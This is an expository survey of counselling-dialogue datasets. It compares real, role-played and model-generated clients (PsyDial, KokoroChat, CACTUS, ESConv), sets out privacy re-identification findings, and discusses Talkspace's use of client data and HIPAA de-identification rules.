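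| MeChat | 3.37 | 66.8% | 30.9% |
| SoulChat | 3.32 | 69.9% | 28.1% |
| Model trained on the closest unrefined reconstruction | 3.22 | 70.7% | 26.1% |

PsyDial's model came first, though its small lead over CPsyCounX in the ratings could be due to chance. The judge agreed fairly well with licensed counsellors (a kappa of 0.67). But Qiu and Lan found that such judges favour longer replies, and step 4 had made the counsellor turns 28% longer, so part of PsyDial's advantage over the real sessions and the textbooks may come from length.

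The most informative comparison is between the real sessions and the unrefined reconstructions, because their counsellor turns are nearly identical and the main difference is who wrote the client's turns. The judge preferred the model trained on real sessions about 62% of the time and the one trained on unrefined reconstructions about 33%. Real clients' words therefore seem to have made better training data, probably because the counsellors were replying to them. Refinement more than made up for the loss in this test, but it did so by changing the counsellor's replies to suit the invented client.

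Two licensed counsellors also role-played 60 client cases with the models. Qiu and Lan report that their model listened better than CPsyCounX, which asked more questions. They illustrate this with the case of a doctoral student who had neglected his girlfriend on Valentine's Day, but give no scores for these conversations.

### How much of the client's language remains

GPT-4o wrote all the client turns in PsyDial, partly from a post by someone other than the client and partly from hints in the counsellor's replies. These turns are therefore mainly evidence of how GPT-4o portrays Chinese clients describing distress to a counsellor. PsyDial's clients also resemble synthetic ones on other measures.

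The paper reports that real clients in the 2,382 sessions used 41,231 different words, while the clients in PsyDial's rewritten versions use 21,723 in almost exactly the same amount of text. Some of the lost words may be names or typing errors, but a model that removed nearly half the vocabulary probably also removed unusual ways of describing a feeling.

Qiu and Lan nevertheless say that PsyDial is lexically diverse, based on a measure they call lexical diversity density:

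LDD = (different words as a percentage of all words) × (different words per dialogue)

PsyDial's clients score 9.9 on it, compared with 0.4 for SmileChat's and 0.08 for SoulChat's. This comparison is unfair to the larger datasets because the number of different words grows much more slowly than the number of dialogues. A dataset with 55,000 dialogues will score low however varied each one is. The original sessions are the right comparison because they match PsyDial in size, and their clients score 35.7.

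The clients' problems also changed. Qiu and Lan had a model label the topics of each dialogue before and after rewriting. Anxiety rose from 629 dialogues to 941 and stress from 407 to 645. Health problems fell from 212 to 98, gender identity from 97 to 25 and loss from 131 to 90. These automatic labels are rough, but the clients in the rewritten dialogues appear more generally anxious, with fewer specific problems.

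Psych8k and MentalChat16K keep more of the facts about the client, because their models summarised what people had said instead of inventing it, but they keep very little of how the client spoke. The models were instructed to write more than 50 words for the client every time, so neither dataset can show how someone avoids a question or gives a one-word answer. The counsellor's turns in Psych8k are also longer than the client's, at 72 words to 52, whereas in Xinling the clients wrote longer turns than their counsellors.

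### What a model can guess without a name

The facts kept in a rewritten session can identify a person as well as a name can. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model can infer about a person from a single conversation.

The team took 240 profiles from an American health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person and was told to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, occupation, marital status and history of counselling, with up to three ranked guesses for each.

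On average it found evidence for nine attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Dividing the correct attributes by all 21 gives the share of the profile that it recovered: 33% counting only first guesses and 41% counting all three. For a single attribute, the team calculated:

expected exposure = share of conversations that reveal it × share of guesses that are right

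For age, this is about 41% (47.1% × 86.7%). In the worst case, GPT-5.4 recovered 15 attributes of a 43-year-old married mother who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression.

All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes, and 45% exposed all six. Both figures count an attribute as exposed if any of three guesses is right, which makes them less alarming than they sound. Wang and colleagues point out that one attribute, a distress score, has only three levels, so three guesses are certain to include the right one. Two others are yes-or-no questions about counselling, with only two possible answers. The results also include no comparison with always guessing the most common answer, so it is hard to tell how much the conversations themselves contributed to the correct guesses.

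The first-guess results for age and occupation are better evidence that removing names is not enough. GPT-5.4 got occupation right in 65% of the conversations where it found any evidence, without needing a name. The study did not try to identify anyone, and knowing someone's age, job and family does not reveal who they are. But a colleague at the same hospital might recognise the 43-year-old from those details alone. Psych8k's Sara is in a similar position. Her rewritten exchange omits her name but keeps the lost baby, a depression after a break-up in her late twenties, her mother's antidepressants and her hope of another pregnancy.

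Splitting a session into pairs may help protect privacy if nobody can tell which pairs came from the same session. Xu and colleagues kept MentalChat16K's pairs in their original order so that users could reconstruct the context, but this also makes it easier to collect everything one caregiver said.

The exact percentages may not apply to real clients, because Claude was working from a list of the same attributes that GPT-5.4 later had to guess. Wang and colleagues compared the conversations with HOPE, the set of counselling videos whose clients may have been acting. The number of attributes revealed was almost the same, at 9.0 and 9.1, but the attributes were different. Claude's characters revealed how depressed they were more often (in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% in HOPE), but revealed their sex (25%, compared with 86%) and age (47%, compared with 88%) less often.

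If real clients are more like those in HOPE, the study overstates how much they reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. The second error matters more for re-identification. Real clients also mention things no survey asks about, such as a jacket on the back seat.

The same method could test PsyDial more strictly than a comparison by eye. If the platform recorded its clients' age, sex and occupation, researchers could use a model to infer them from each finished dialogue and check whether its guesses matched the original client more often than chance. Running the model on their own computers would keep the real records private.

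## KokoroChat and synthetic dialogues: can invented clients stand in for real ones?

KokoroChat is a set of 6,589 Japanese counselling sessions in which trained counsellors and trainees typed both the counsellor's and the client's messages. It contains no real client's words, so its makers, unlike PsyDial's, had nothing to disguise or rewrite. Other developers have language models write both sides. Invented clients have proved useful for teaching a model how a counsellor should reply. They are weaker evidence of how clients talk, and most studies that try to measure how they differ from real clients have compared them with people who were not in treatment either.

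### Counsellors who play clients

Qi, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) collected the KokoroChat sessions between March 2020 and September 2024 on a platform where members of a Japanese counselling association practise their skills. Of the 480 people who took part, over a third were professional counsellors. The rest had studied for six months to a year and hoped to qualify. More than 80% played both counsellor and client at different times. Ting and colleagues wrongly list the clients as crowd workers.

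A session usually lasts an hour. The counsellor types at a computer and the client uses LINE, a phone messaging app, as in real online counselling in Japan. The person playing the counsellor can choose the topic and the client's state of mind, including whether the client is suicidal, or leave these choices to the person playing the client. The platform does not allow players to discuss their own real concerns.

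Players knew that the platform would store their conversations and might share them with outside researchers, so they gave much clearer consent than forum posters or Crisis Text Line's texters did.

About 20% of the KokoroChat sessions concern family problems other than marriage, 17% work and 14% school. The players were adults, so any schoolchild in the sessions is an adult's portrayal.

*KokoroChat*'s dataset card (2025) lists a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and sharing adapted versions. Researchers from the same laboratory have published English and Chinese translations. For *Multilingual KokoroChat*, Suzuki, Qi and Inaba (2026) had three models translate each session, then combined the best parts. The English version lacks seven sessions and the Chinese version lacks 24 because they triggered the models' safety filters. Those sessions probably included some of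 the most serious material.

Translation can also change how a client sounds. The translation instructions called for "polite and natural expressions". In one exchange, one model's translation had the client admit to an "uncool side", but the combined translation used the harsher "a pathetic side". The Japanese text is the better source for studying how clients describe themselves.

### What the client players' ratings measure

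After each session, the person who played the client rates the counsellor from 0 to 5 on 20 items, such as whether they felt understood and whether the counsellor summarised well. The average total is about 64 out of 100. Three further checks cover serious problems, and players flagged 215 sessions, nearly always because they would not want to continue with that counsellor.

The ratings help to select training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Japanese version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on different parts of the collection. Five professional counsellors compared the models' replies and preferred the model trained on 2,601 higher-rated sessions to the one trained on all 6,471 available for training. Both did worse than GPT-4o, a much larger model that has since been superseded.

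The ratings are less useful as a measure of whether counselling helps. The person giving them has no real problem to relieve and may be playing the counsellor next time. The counsellor sees the scores immediately, which may encourage generous ratings. Raters have also learned what good counselling is supposed to look like. *Beyond Reflection* (2026) used the ratings to study which techniques are associated with good sessions and highlights affirmation, but one of the 20 items covers acknowledgement and affirmation, so part of that link is built into the questionnaire.

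### OnCoCo: messages that experts wrote

OnCoCo, short for "Online Counseling Conversations", is a smaller German dataset with English translations. Experts and specially instructed students wrote its 2,778 messages, modelling them on public forums and classroom role-plays (Albrecht, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025, *OnCoCo 1.0*). The researchers decided against anonymising real sessions because the existing collections lacked explicit consent for research or raised other ethical concerns.

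Each counsellor message has one of 38 labels, and each client message has one of 28. The labels are unusually detailed. For example, questions about hobbies have a different label from questions about other parts of the client's life, and the client line "It's more about my brother than about me" is labelled as concern for another person. Anyone may reuse the dataset, even commercially, if they credit the team and share adapted versions on the same terms.

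The best program trained on OnCoCo labels 80% of messages correctly, which Albrecht and colleagues consider comparable to human performance. It might do less well on real clients' messages, which often fit several labels or none. Some labels also have few examples. The eight labels for ways counsellors help clients solve a problem share 71 messages, an average of about nine each.

### How language models invent a session

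CACTUS, released in 2024, contains 31,577 English dialogues of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which clients learn to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. Nobody typed or spoke any of them. Gong and colleagues describe how its makers produced them:

1. GPT-3.5 turned a short description of a person and a negative thought into an intake form, like one a new client would fill in. The makers gave each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude.
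2. GPT-3.5 chose three techniques and planned how to lead the client to a more balanced thought, which the makers already had.
3. GPT-4o wrote the whole conversation in one go, playing both speakers. Human raters had found this more natural than two models talking to each other.
4. GPT-3.5 scored the counsellor's skill. The makers kept dialogues of 20 to 35 turns with an average score of at least 5 out of 6, which was 86% of them.

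Suppose the man who sits in his parked car were a client in CACTUS. His intake form might include the thought "If I go in, I'll fall apart in front of her", and the plan might lead him to "She would want to help me." GPT-4o would already have that plan when it wrote his first line. A real counsellor would have to find out what the client thought, and the client might never accept that second thought.

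In SimPsyDial, one copy of GPT-4 plays a client based on a PsyQA post, and another plays the counsellor. The client has instructions to write one or two sentences at a time and reveal the problem gradually, but none about resisting the counsellor. Near the end, the counsellor asks the client to sum up what has improved. Neither copy writes both sides of the dialogue, but the setup still makes a hopeful ending likely.

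### Clients who say too much and agree too easily

Qi and Inaba compared four synthetic datasets with KokoroChat, AnnoMI and PsyDial. The synthetic conversations were much shorter. With consecutive messages from the same speaker merged, SmileChat averaged 5.6 exchanges and CACTUS 15, compared with about 36 for KokoroChat and AnnoMI.

The length of clients' messages also changed differently over the conversation. In KokoroChat, clients started with short messages, wrote more as they explained the problem, and wrote less again towards the end. In the synthetic datasets, the longest messages generally came at the start.

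Qi and Inaba then had a small Gemini model label the function of each client message. Clients in KokoroChat and AnnoMI often gave a brief answer or just showed that they were following. Synthetic clients did this less, and they gave more detailed descriptions, asked for more advice and expressed more positive emotion. The labels are rough, since two people agreed on them only moderately (a kappa of 0.58), but the differences fit the pattern in message length.

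PsyDial's sessions are as long as KokoroChat's, but its clients behave like those in the synthetic datasets. A model therefore seems to produce this kind of client even when given a real counsellor's replies.

To make synthetic sessions more realistic, Qi and Inaba trained a model on 1,006 highly rated KokoroChat sessions to plan a sequence of moves, such as a question, a short answer and a reflection. Another model then expands a brief dialogue to follow that plan. Two models used as judges gave the original SmileChat dialogues an average score of 1.93 out of 5 and the expanded ones 4.28. When a model was simply asked to lengthen the originals, the results scored 2.49.

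The plan clearly affects what the judges value. But one judge and the model that wrote the expansions were both Gemini models, and the moves came from counsellors playing clients. The method can make synthetic clients behave more like those in KokoroChat, who may not behave like real clients.

### Students and a model in the same role

Rudolph and colleagues compared human and model clients more directly. Alongside the 64 role-plays between social-work students, they recorded 74 chats in which students counselled Mixtral 8x7B, whose prompt included the same case studies. A classifier then labelled every sentence.

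| Share of the speaker's sentences | Student as client | Mixtral as client |
|---|---|---|
| Client explains or explores the problem | 59% | 45% |
| Client talks about help or solutions | 11% | 18% |
| Client says goodbye or closes the chat | 6% | 12% |
| Counsellor manages the conversation | 23% | 12% |
| Counsellor asks about or reflects facts | 26% | 36% |

The students stayed with the problem longer, while Mixtral disclosed it quickly and moved on to solutions. The trainee counsellors did about half as much to steer the conversation when the client was Mixtral. If they practise only with a client like this, they may get little experience of bringing a conversation back to the subject.

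Some of the difference may have other causes. The two sets of chats took place on different platforms, and some of the students who talked to Mixtral came from another university. The version of Mixtral used was also old and compressed, so a current model might well play a more reluctant client. The classifier's training data included messages that GPT-4 wrote, which could have made it better at recognising a model's phrasing than a student's.

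### Do synthetic clients recover like people?

Gong and colleagues studied how a client's distress changes during a session. They compared ten datasets: ESConv, AnnoMI, PsyDial, four existing synthetic collections, and three they generated with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their own collections contain 2,050 conversations. In some, one model wrote both speakers, and in others two models took turns.

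GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, labelled each message with one of 38 emotions, using an extended version of the labels developed for EMPATH. The team converted the labels into distress scores and grouped the conversations into five typical patterns of distress. The table lists the results of the team's early trial runs separately from those of its later, controlled runs.

| Dataset | Client ends on a positive message | How often the client's mood changes between messages | Most common course |
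|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 67% | 39% | Early relief (30%) |
| AnnoMI | 28% | 41% | Lasting moderate distress (64%) |
| PsyDial | 57% | 34% | Steady improvement from high distress (27%) |
| CACTUS | 78% | 21% | Late recovery (34%) |
| SimPsyDial | 84% | 33% | Late recovery (29%) |
| PsyChain | 88% | 22% | Steady improvement from high distress (57%) |
| PsychEval | 48% | 51% | Lasting moderate distress (56%) |
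| Early runs, one model | 48% | 14% | Unresolved high distress (45%) |
| Early runs, two models | 7% | 6% | Unresolved high distress (93%) |
| Controlled runs, one model | 61% | 24% | Steady improvement from high distress (45%) |
| Controlled runs, two models | 20% | 12% | Unresolved high distress (78%) |

Only some synthetic clients recover too easily. Those in SimPsyDial and PsyChain usually cheer up, while those in the two-model runs hardly improve. The clients' instructions explain much of this difference. Gong and colleagues told their clients to be reluctant and to doubt suggestions. PsychEval required its clients to show changing emotions and some resistance, and their moods changed more often than any other clients'. PsychEval also spreads each treatment over six to ten sessions, so a client who is still unhappy after one session may be realistic.

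The more consistent finding is that synthetic conversations resemble one another. ESConv's conversations were spread across all five courses, and their distress patterns varied more than those in any other dataset. Generating another thousand conversations with the same instructions may therefore add very few new kinds of client.

However, ESConv is a questionable standard. Its conversations are ordinary emotional-support chats, while Gong and colleagues instructed their models to imitate Crisis Text Line. People texting a crisis line may well start more distressed and recover less. A polite thank-you can also be mistaken for recovery, as in EMPATH. The team checked Luna's labels on 50 ESConv conversations against those of two other models, which agreed with it fairly well (kappas of 0.64 and 0.68), but all three models could misread the conversations in the same way.

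The supporters differed as well. In ESConv, the two most common techniques, questions and affirmation, made up 44% of supporters' messages. In PsychEval, questions and suggestions made up 94%. ESConv's supporters talked about their own lives in 12% of messages, which synthetic counsellors almost never did. This is not necessarily a fault in the synthetic data, because ESConv's supporters were acting as peers, and professional counsellors usually avoid talking about themselves.

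### Measuring whether a reply makes a difference

Gong and colleagues' most important test asks whether the counsellor's reply affects how the client feels next. They used conditional mutual information, written I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t). Here X_t is the counsellor's technique, Y_t is the client's distress before the reply (low, medium or high) and Y_{t+1} is the distress after it. The measure shows how much knowing the technique helps to predict the client's next state when the current state is already known:

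I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t) = sum of p(y_t, x_t, y_{t+1}) × log₂[p(y_{t+1} | y_t, x_t) / p(y_{t+1} | y_t)]

The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

For example, imagine 200 moments when a counsellor replies. The client is distressed in 100 of them, and in 40 of those the client is calmer in their next message. The counsellor asks a question half the time and makes a suggestion the other half.

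| Reply to a distressed client | Client's next message | Cases | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Calmer | 10 | 0.05 × log₂(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.050 |
| Question | Still distressed | 40 | 0.20 × log₂(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.083 |
| Suggestion | Calmer | 30 | 0.15 × log₂(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.088 |
| Suggestion | Still distressed | 20 | 0.10 × log₂(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.058 |

In the other 100 cases, the client is already calm and equally likely to stay calm after either reply, so these cases add nothing to the total, which is about 0.06 bits. The total would have been zero if suggestions and questions had worked equally well with distressed clients.

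A high value can still be misleading, because counsellors may save their suggestions for the end of a session, when clients are calming down anyway. To allow for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled the techniques among moments with the same current distress in the same fifth of the conversation, then recalculated the value. They did this many times and subtracted the average from the original value to get the stage-adjusted value. The subtraction also removes the small positive result that chance alone would produce.

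ESConv's stage-adjusted value is 0.039 bits. That is small compared with the roughly 1.6 bits in three equally likely states, but most synthetic datasets score lower. SimPsyDial scores 0.016 bits. The controlled two-model runs score 0.004 bits, which means the counsellor's actions in those runs were almost useless for predicting how the client would feel.

Two results complicate this. CACTUS scores 0.040, about the same as ESConv, although GPT-4o wrote both speakers. AnnoMI, in which people spoke every line, scores only 0.012. Gong and colleagues attribute CACTUS's score to the use of one model for both sides, which lets it generate a reply and the reaction to it together. That is plausible, but the two results mean that the score alone does not show whether a conversation is real or written by a model.

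The team repeated the calculation with the counsellor's emotion in place of technique. Every synthetic dataset then scored well below ESConv's 0.019 bits, while AnnoMI and PsyDial did not differ significantly from ESConv. This version separates human from synthetic conversations better.

### Can better instructions fix it?

Gong and colleagues then changed the instructions to GPT-4o. They told the model that clients should not recover just because the conversation was ending. They also gave each client different circumstances, such as few ways of coping, and told the model to make the client's feelings depend on the emotional tone of the counsellor's last message. For each measure, they compared 100 conversations written with the original instructions with 100 written with the changed ones.

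| Measure | Original instructions | Changed instructions | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client ends on a positive message | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| Point in the conversation where recovery begins | 26% | 38% | 56% |
| Later messages in which the client remains recovered | 41% | 46% | 53% |
| Share of conversations following the most common course | 42% | 36% | 30% |
| Link between technique and next state, stage-adjusted | 0.007 bits | 0.013 bits | 0.039 bits |
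| Link between counsellor's emotion and next state, stage-adjusted | 0.001 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Average change in distress after a counsellor's message | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The overall shape of the conversations became more like ESConv's, but the immediate effect of the counsellor's messages barely changed. Gong and colleagues conclude that using instructions to control when a client recovers is much easier than using them to make the client respond to what the counsellor has just said.

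With so few conversations, some of the apparent successes may be luck. A rise from 53% to 58% is well within chance. The team counts the rise from 0.007 to 0.013 bits as a failure, but it closes about a fifth of the gap to ESConv, which would have passed the 15% threshold the team mentions for later tests. The instruction also mentioned the counsellor's tone but not technique.

Later tests with three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make the conclusion more convincing. After the change, the link between technique and next state was between 0.008 and 0.012 bits, and had fallen in two of the models. Having one model write a whole conversation from a written description does not seem to produce responsive clients, even when the model is good. The team did not test whether fine-tuning on real sessions would produce them.

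### Are the clients in RealCBT real?

A dataset of recorded therapy would be a better standard than ESConv. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RealCBT as a collection of "authentic" cognitive behavioural therapy. It contains transcripts of 76 YouTube and Vimeo videos that average 16 minutes.

The name is stronger than the team's selection criteria justify. One of the search terms was "CBT role play". A video had to show one counsellor and one client, have little narration, deal with a suitable problem and last at least three minutes, but the client didn't have to be in treatment. The team also looked at each video's views, likes and channel owner, which may show that a professional made it but not that the client was real.

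Some of the published lines in RealCBT sound acted. One client tells the counsellor, "I really want to go out with y'all", and then apologises for having to study. The client could be practising how to turn down friends, a normal exercise in this kind of therapy, or the video could be a dramatised scene. RealCBT, like HOPE, may therefore include acted sessions.

Wang and colleagues compared 58 of the sessions with samples from CACTUS on the same problems. They used a dictionary to score the emotional meaning of individual words, then tracked the scores through each session. They report that the human sessions were more emotionally varied, most clearly in arousal, or how calm or agitated the words are. The evidence was much weaker for clients alone, and CACTUS clients varied slightly more in how positive or negative their words were.

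The team also compared how emotions changed over time and found almost no correlation (0.014) between CACTUS clients and the people in the videos. It treats this as a failure to imitate real clients, but the people in the videos correlated just as weakly with one another (0.015), so an accurate imitation would also have scored close to zero. The correlation among CACTUS clients, 0.215, is more informative. Like Gong and colleagues' results, it suggests that synthetic clients are too similar to each other.

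### How real is the human side?

Most of these studies present their results as a comparison between models and people, but hardly any of those people had come for therapy.

| Human comparison | Who spoke as the client? | Whose trouble was it? |
|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowd workers | Possibly their own |
| KokoroChat | Counsellors and trainees | Nobody's, if they followed the rules |
| The German role-plays | Social-work students | A case study's |
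| AnnoMI | People in training videos | Nobody's |
| RealCBT | People in online videos | Unknown, and probably often nobody's |

ESConv comes closest to using real clients, because its help-seekers discussed a personal difficulty. But they were paid to take part, and a paid participant may be more willing to talk, and more likely to feel better by the end, than someone who seeks help because they cannot sleep.

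Comparing models with role-players is still useful because a person pretending to be a client gives short answers, holds things back and reacts to what the counsellor says, and models often fail to do even that. These comparisons do not measure how much role-players differ from clients in treatment.

KokoroChat's role-played clients may be quite different from real ones. They write just over a third of the text, a similar share to SmileChat's synthetic clients, while clients in the SmileChat team's real sessions wrote nearly two-thirds. This is only a hint, because the languages and platforms differ and KokoroChat's clients were typing on phones. One possible explanation is that trained counsellors playing clients may leave room for their colleagues to practise, whereas people in trouble may need to talk.

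The few studies with access to real help-seekers provide better evidence. EMPATH's real texters moved directly from a negative to a positive message more often than synthetic ones did, and the real clients in PsyDial's source conversations used nearly twice as many different words as the model that replaced them. These results suggest that synthetic clients are less varied than real ones, and that a realistic client doesn't always have to improve slowly.

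### The case for invented clients

Privacy is the strongest argument for invented clients. If a counsellor made up a client's problem in KokoroChat, nobody can recognise that client, and every message in OnCoCo could be published. The argument is weaker for SimPsyDial and other dialogues that start from real posts, because the poster's story may still be recognisable.

Invented clients also make larger datasets possible. CACTUS has more than 200 times as many conversations as AnnoMI. Developers can also request rare situations that public datasets often leave out, such as the suicidal crises that SoulChat's makers removed. On KokoroChat's platform, a trainee can practise with a colleague playing someone who is suicidal, and can make mistakes without hurting anyone. But invented crises, like performed sessions, cannot show how often a chatbot would miss a real crisis.

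Synthetic therapy dialogues have also helped train programs that detect empathy with the EPITOME scheme. In *Synthetic Empathy*, Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues (2025) found that adding them to the original Reddit exchanges improved the F1 score by up to 10%, and that replacing the Reddit exchanges altogether made little difference. This task depends mainly on the supporter's words, so a slightly unnatural client may do little harm. Matching Reddit data is also easier than matching real therapy sessions.

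### Therabot's change of training data

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the best-known example of a system trained on invented conversations. Its developers tried real language first. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that an early version was trained on mental-health forums. When a user said they were depressed, it tended to reply as if it were depressed too, describing its own despair. The team then tried a version trained on transcripts of therapy sessions, which made encouraging noises and fell back on clichés, such as tracing the user's problems to their mother.

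The developers therefore wrote their own dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, with help from clinical experts. Both failures are understandable. A model trained to continue forum posts learns to sound like the people who wrote them, including those in distress. Transcripts contain many short sounds that mean little without the voice and the face. ChatCounselor's makers condensed their transcripts for the same reason. More capable models or more careful selection of the transcripts might have avoided some of these problems.

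Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested the finished chatbot, Therabot, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Both improvements were significantly greater than those on the waiting list.

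The people in the trial had real symptoms, so this is much stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a single reply. It shows that a chatbot trained on invented conversations can help people. It does not show that invented conversations are better than real ones, because no group used a version trained on carefully chosen real sessions. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, so we can't tell whether the chatbot would have recognised every crisis by itself.

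## Talkspace and SimplePractice: transcripts held by companies

Some of the largest collections of real clients' language belong to companies that provide therapy or sell software to therapists. Talkspace, an American company that started in 2012, lets clients message a licensed therapist or meet one by video. SimplePractice sells software that therapists use for billing, scheduling and notes. Both companies hold clients' words, but neither offers them for download.

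At an investor conference in January, Talkspace (2025) said it held 140 million messages and 8 billion words, along with 6.2 million assessments, 4.3 million "psych notes" and 1.2 million diagnoses. This collection is still growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Talkspace's therapists held 933,000 sessions in the first half of 2026 with clients covered by insurance or an employee assistance plan.

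SimplePractice could collect even more transcripts. *The Biggest Challenges in Independent Mental Health Practice & Potential Solutions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that independent clinicians delivered 113.6 million sessions in a year, based on SimplePractice's data on more than 245,000 practitioners. Transcripts of one in a thousand of those sessions would make a collection about twenty times the size of Alexander Street's.

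Companies have commercial as well as privacy reasons to keep such text from outsiders. Talkspace described its "huge data set" to investors as part of its competitive advantage. Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs* (2025) reported that the company was considering licensing its models to other organisations. Such a licence would let others use the models without reading the text they were trained on.

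Outsiders therefore cannot check some claims. Talkspace's chief executive, Jon Cohen, told investors that an algorithm could predict suicide from a conversation with 86% accuracy. A 2021 study listed on Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* page tested a program on an easier task, recognising sentences with suicidal content. The program scored about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a program predicts rare events. In the teenagers' phone entries that Bloom and colleagues studied, a program that never flagged anything would have been more than 99% accurate.

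### Did clients' messages train Tee?

Talkspace launched Tee, an AI agent for adults, on 9 June 2026. It costs $19.99 a month after a free week, and it passes conversations to a clinician if they suggest a serious risk. Cohen says Tee is not therapy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which interviewed him, reports that Talkspace built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data. It lists diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes among these data, but not messages.

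The figure is hard to explain without the messages. Talkspace's January 2025 counts of assessments, diagnoses, notes, ratings, plans, goals and "clinical integrations" add up to only about 20 million, or about 160 million with messages included. Either the collection has grown a great deal or Talkspace is counting something smaller than a message or a note.

Talkspace's other statements also suggest that messages contributed to the model. It told investors that its data bank was designed to analyse "redacted session transcripts" and build anonymised client vignettes from them. On the February 2026 call recorded in Talkspace's *Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026), Cohen said the company had trained and fine-tuned the model on its "massive mental health data set". Messages make up most of the items in that data set, so they were probably used, at least through summaries.

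Talkspace has not settled the question in its public documents about Tee. The launch announcement does not mention training data, and the *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 10 November, says only that the models generate text from users' messages and "the data they were trained on".

Knowing what data Tee was trained on would show what kind of client it has learned from. A model trained on messages learns how clients write, while one trained on notes learns how therapists describe them. Talkspace's software now drafts some of those notes. If Talkspace trained Tee mainly on vignettes, the clients it learned from would be closer to those in Psych8k, where a model kept the facts and replaced the wording.

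### What Talkspace's clients agreed to

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that users had consented to share the data, but does not explain how. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use chat transcripts, audio and video to "build, modify, and develop new products". Talkspace tells anyone uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service. The policy also mentions clients' "chat sharing preferences" but does not explain them, so some clients may have made a more specific choice.

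Talkspace includes a client's identifiable health information in a university study only if the client has given written authorisation separate from the privacy policy. A client could therefore receive a consent form for an academic study but only a general policy covering the development of a commercial chatbot.

In 2022, three US senators asked Talkspace whether technology companies could use its clients' data. Its chief legal officer replied that treatment data was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes", according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. That statement is hard to reconcile with using the data to build a product that Talkspace says is not therapy.

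A contract may give some clients stronger protection. New York City pays for Talkspace's service for teenagers, which has more than 45,000 members there. A city spokesperson told Proof News that Talkspace may use the data only to provide the service. Yet in a demonstration for investors in January 2025, an AI-generated podcast for a fictional 14-year-old included the claim that Talkspace had "built a vast dataset from thousands of teens just like you". That data may have come from teenagers elsewhere, or Talkspace may regard the podcasts as part of the service.

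Talkspace's policy allows it to disclose personal data to a buyer. Universal Health Services, a hospital company, has completed its purchase of Talkspace for about $835 million, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice*. Tee is also adding transcripts to Talkspace's collection, and its privacy policy at launch allowed Talkspace to use them to develop new products.

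### A therapy transcript in court

A therapy service that makes de-identified copies still keeps the originals, because it needs named records to treat people. Proof News describes what happened to one nurse practitioner's records. AdventHealth, a healthcare provider, dismissed her in 2021 when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, which AdventHealth offered as a benefit, and wrote to a therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem.

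She later brought a pregnancy discrimination claim against AdventHealth, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers obtained a court order for her Talkspace records and produced a transcript of every word she had typed to the therapist. The therapist told Proof News she was shocked by how much information the lawyers had. A federal judge ruled for AdventHealth, which said it had dismissed the nurse because it was closing a facility for financial reasons. Proof News does not suggest that the transcript decided the case.

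American federal courts normally protect what a client tells a therapist, but a client can lose that protection by making the therapy part of the case. Calling the therapist as a witness may have had that effect here.

A court can order a therapist to hand over notes as well, but notes usually contain much less. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the Psychotherapy Action Network, told Proof News that a therapist might write only a few sentences about a client's progress after a traditional session. For the man in the parked car, the note might be:

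> Client still avoids going home after work. Grief for brother. Discussed ways to tell his wife.

A divorce lawyer would learn only a little from this. In text therapy, the lawyer could get the dated message in which the client says his wife thinks he is working late. Nobody has to decide to record a typed session, because the messages are themselves the record.

### What American privacy law protects

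HIPAA covers identifiable health information held by American healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. They may use it for treatment, payment and running the service without asking the client each time. They generally need the client's written permission to sell it or use it for research, although an ethics or privacy board can waive permission for research. Once data is properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies to it, and a company can use the data to build an AI product without the client's consent. A software supplier such as SimplePractice can de-identify records only if its contract with the therapist allows it.

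A company can have an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small, or it can use the Safe Harbor method, which is a checklist. SimplePractice (2026) lists the 18 kinds of identifier that Safe Harbor requires it to remove:

- names, and places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of some postcodes;
- dates other than years, and ages over 89;
- phone and fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
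- Social Security, medical-record, insurance, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- fingerprints, voiceprints and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The rule also covers identifiers of the client's relatives, employers and household members, and the company must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the client.

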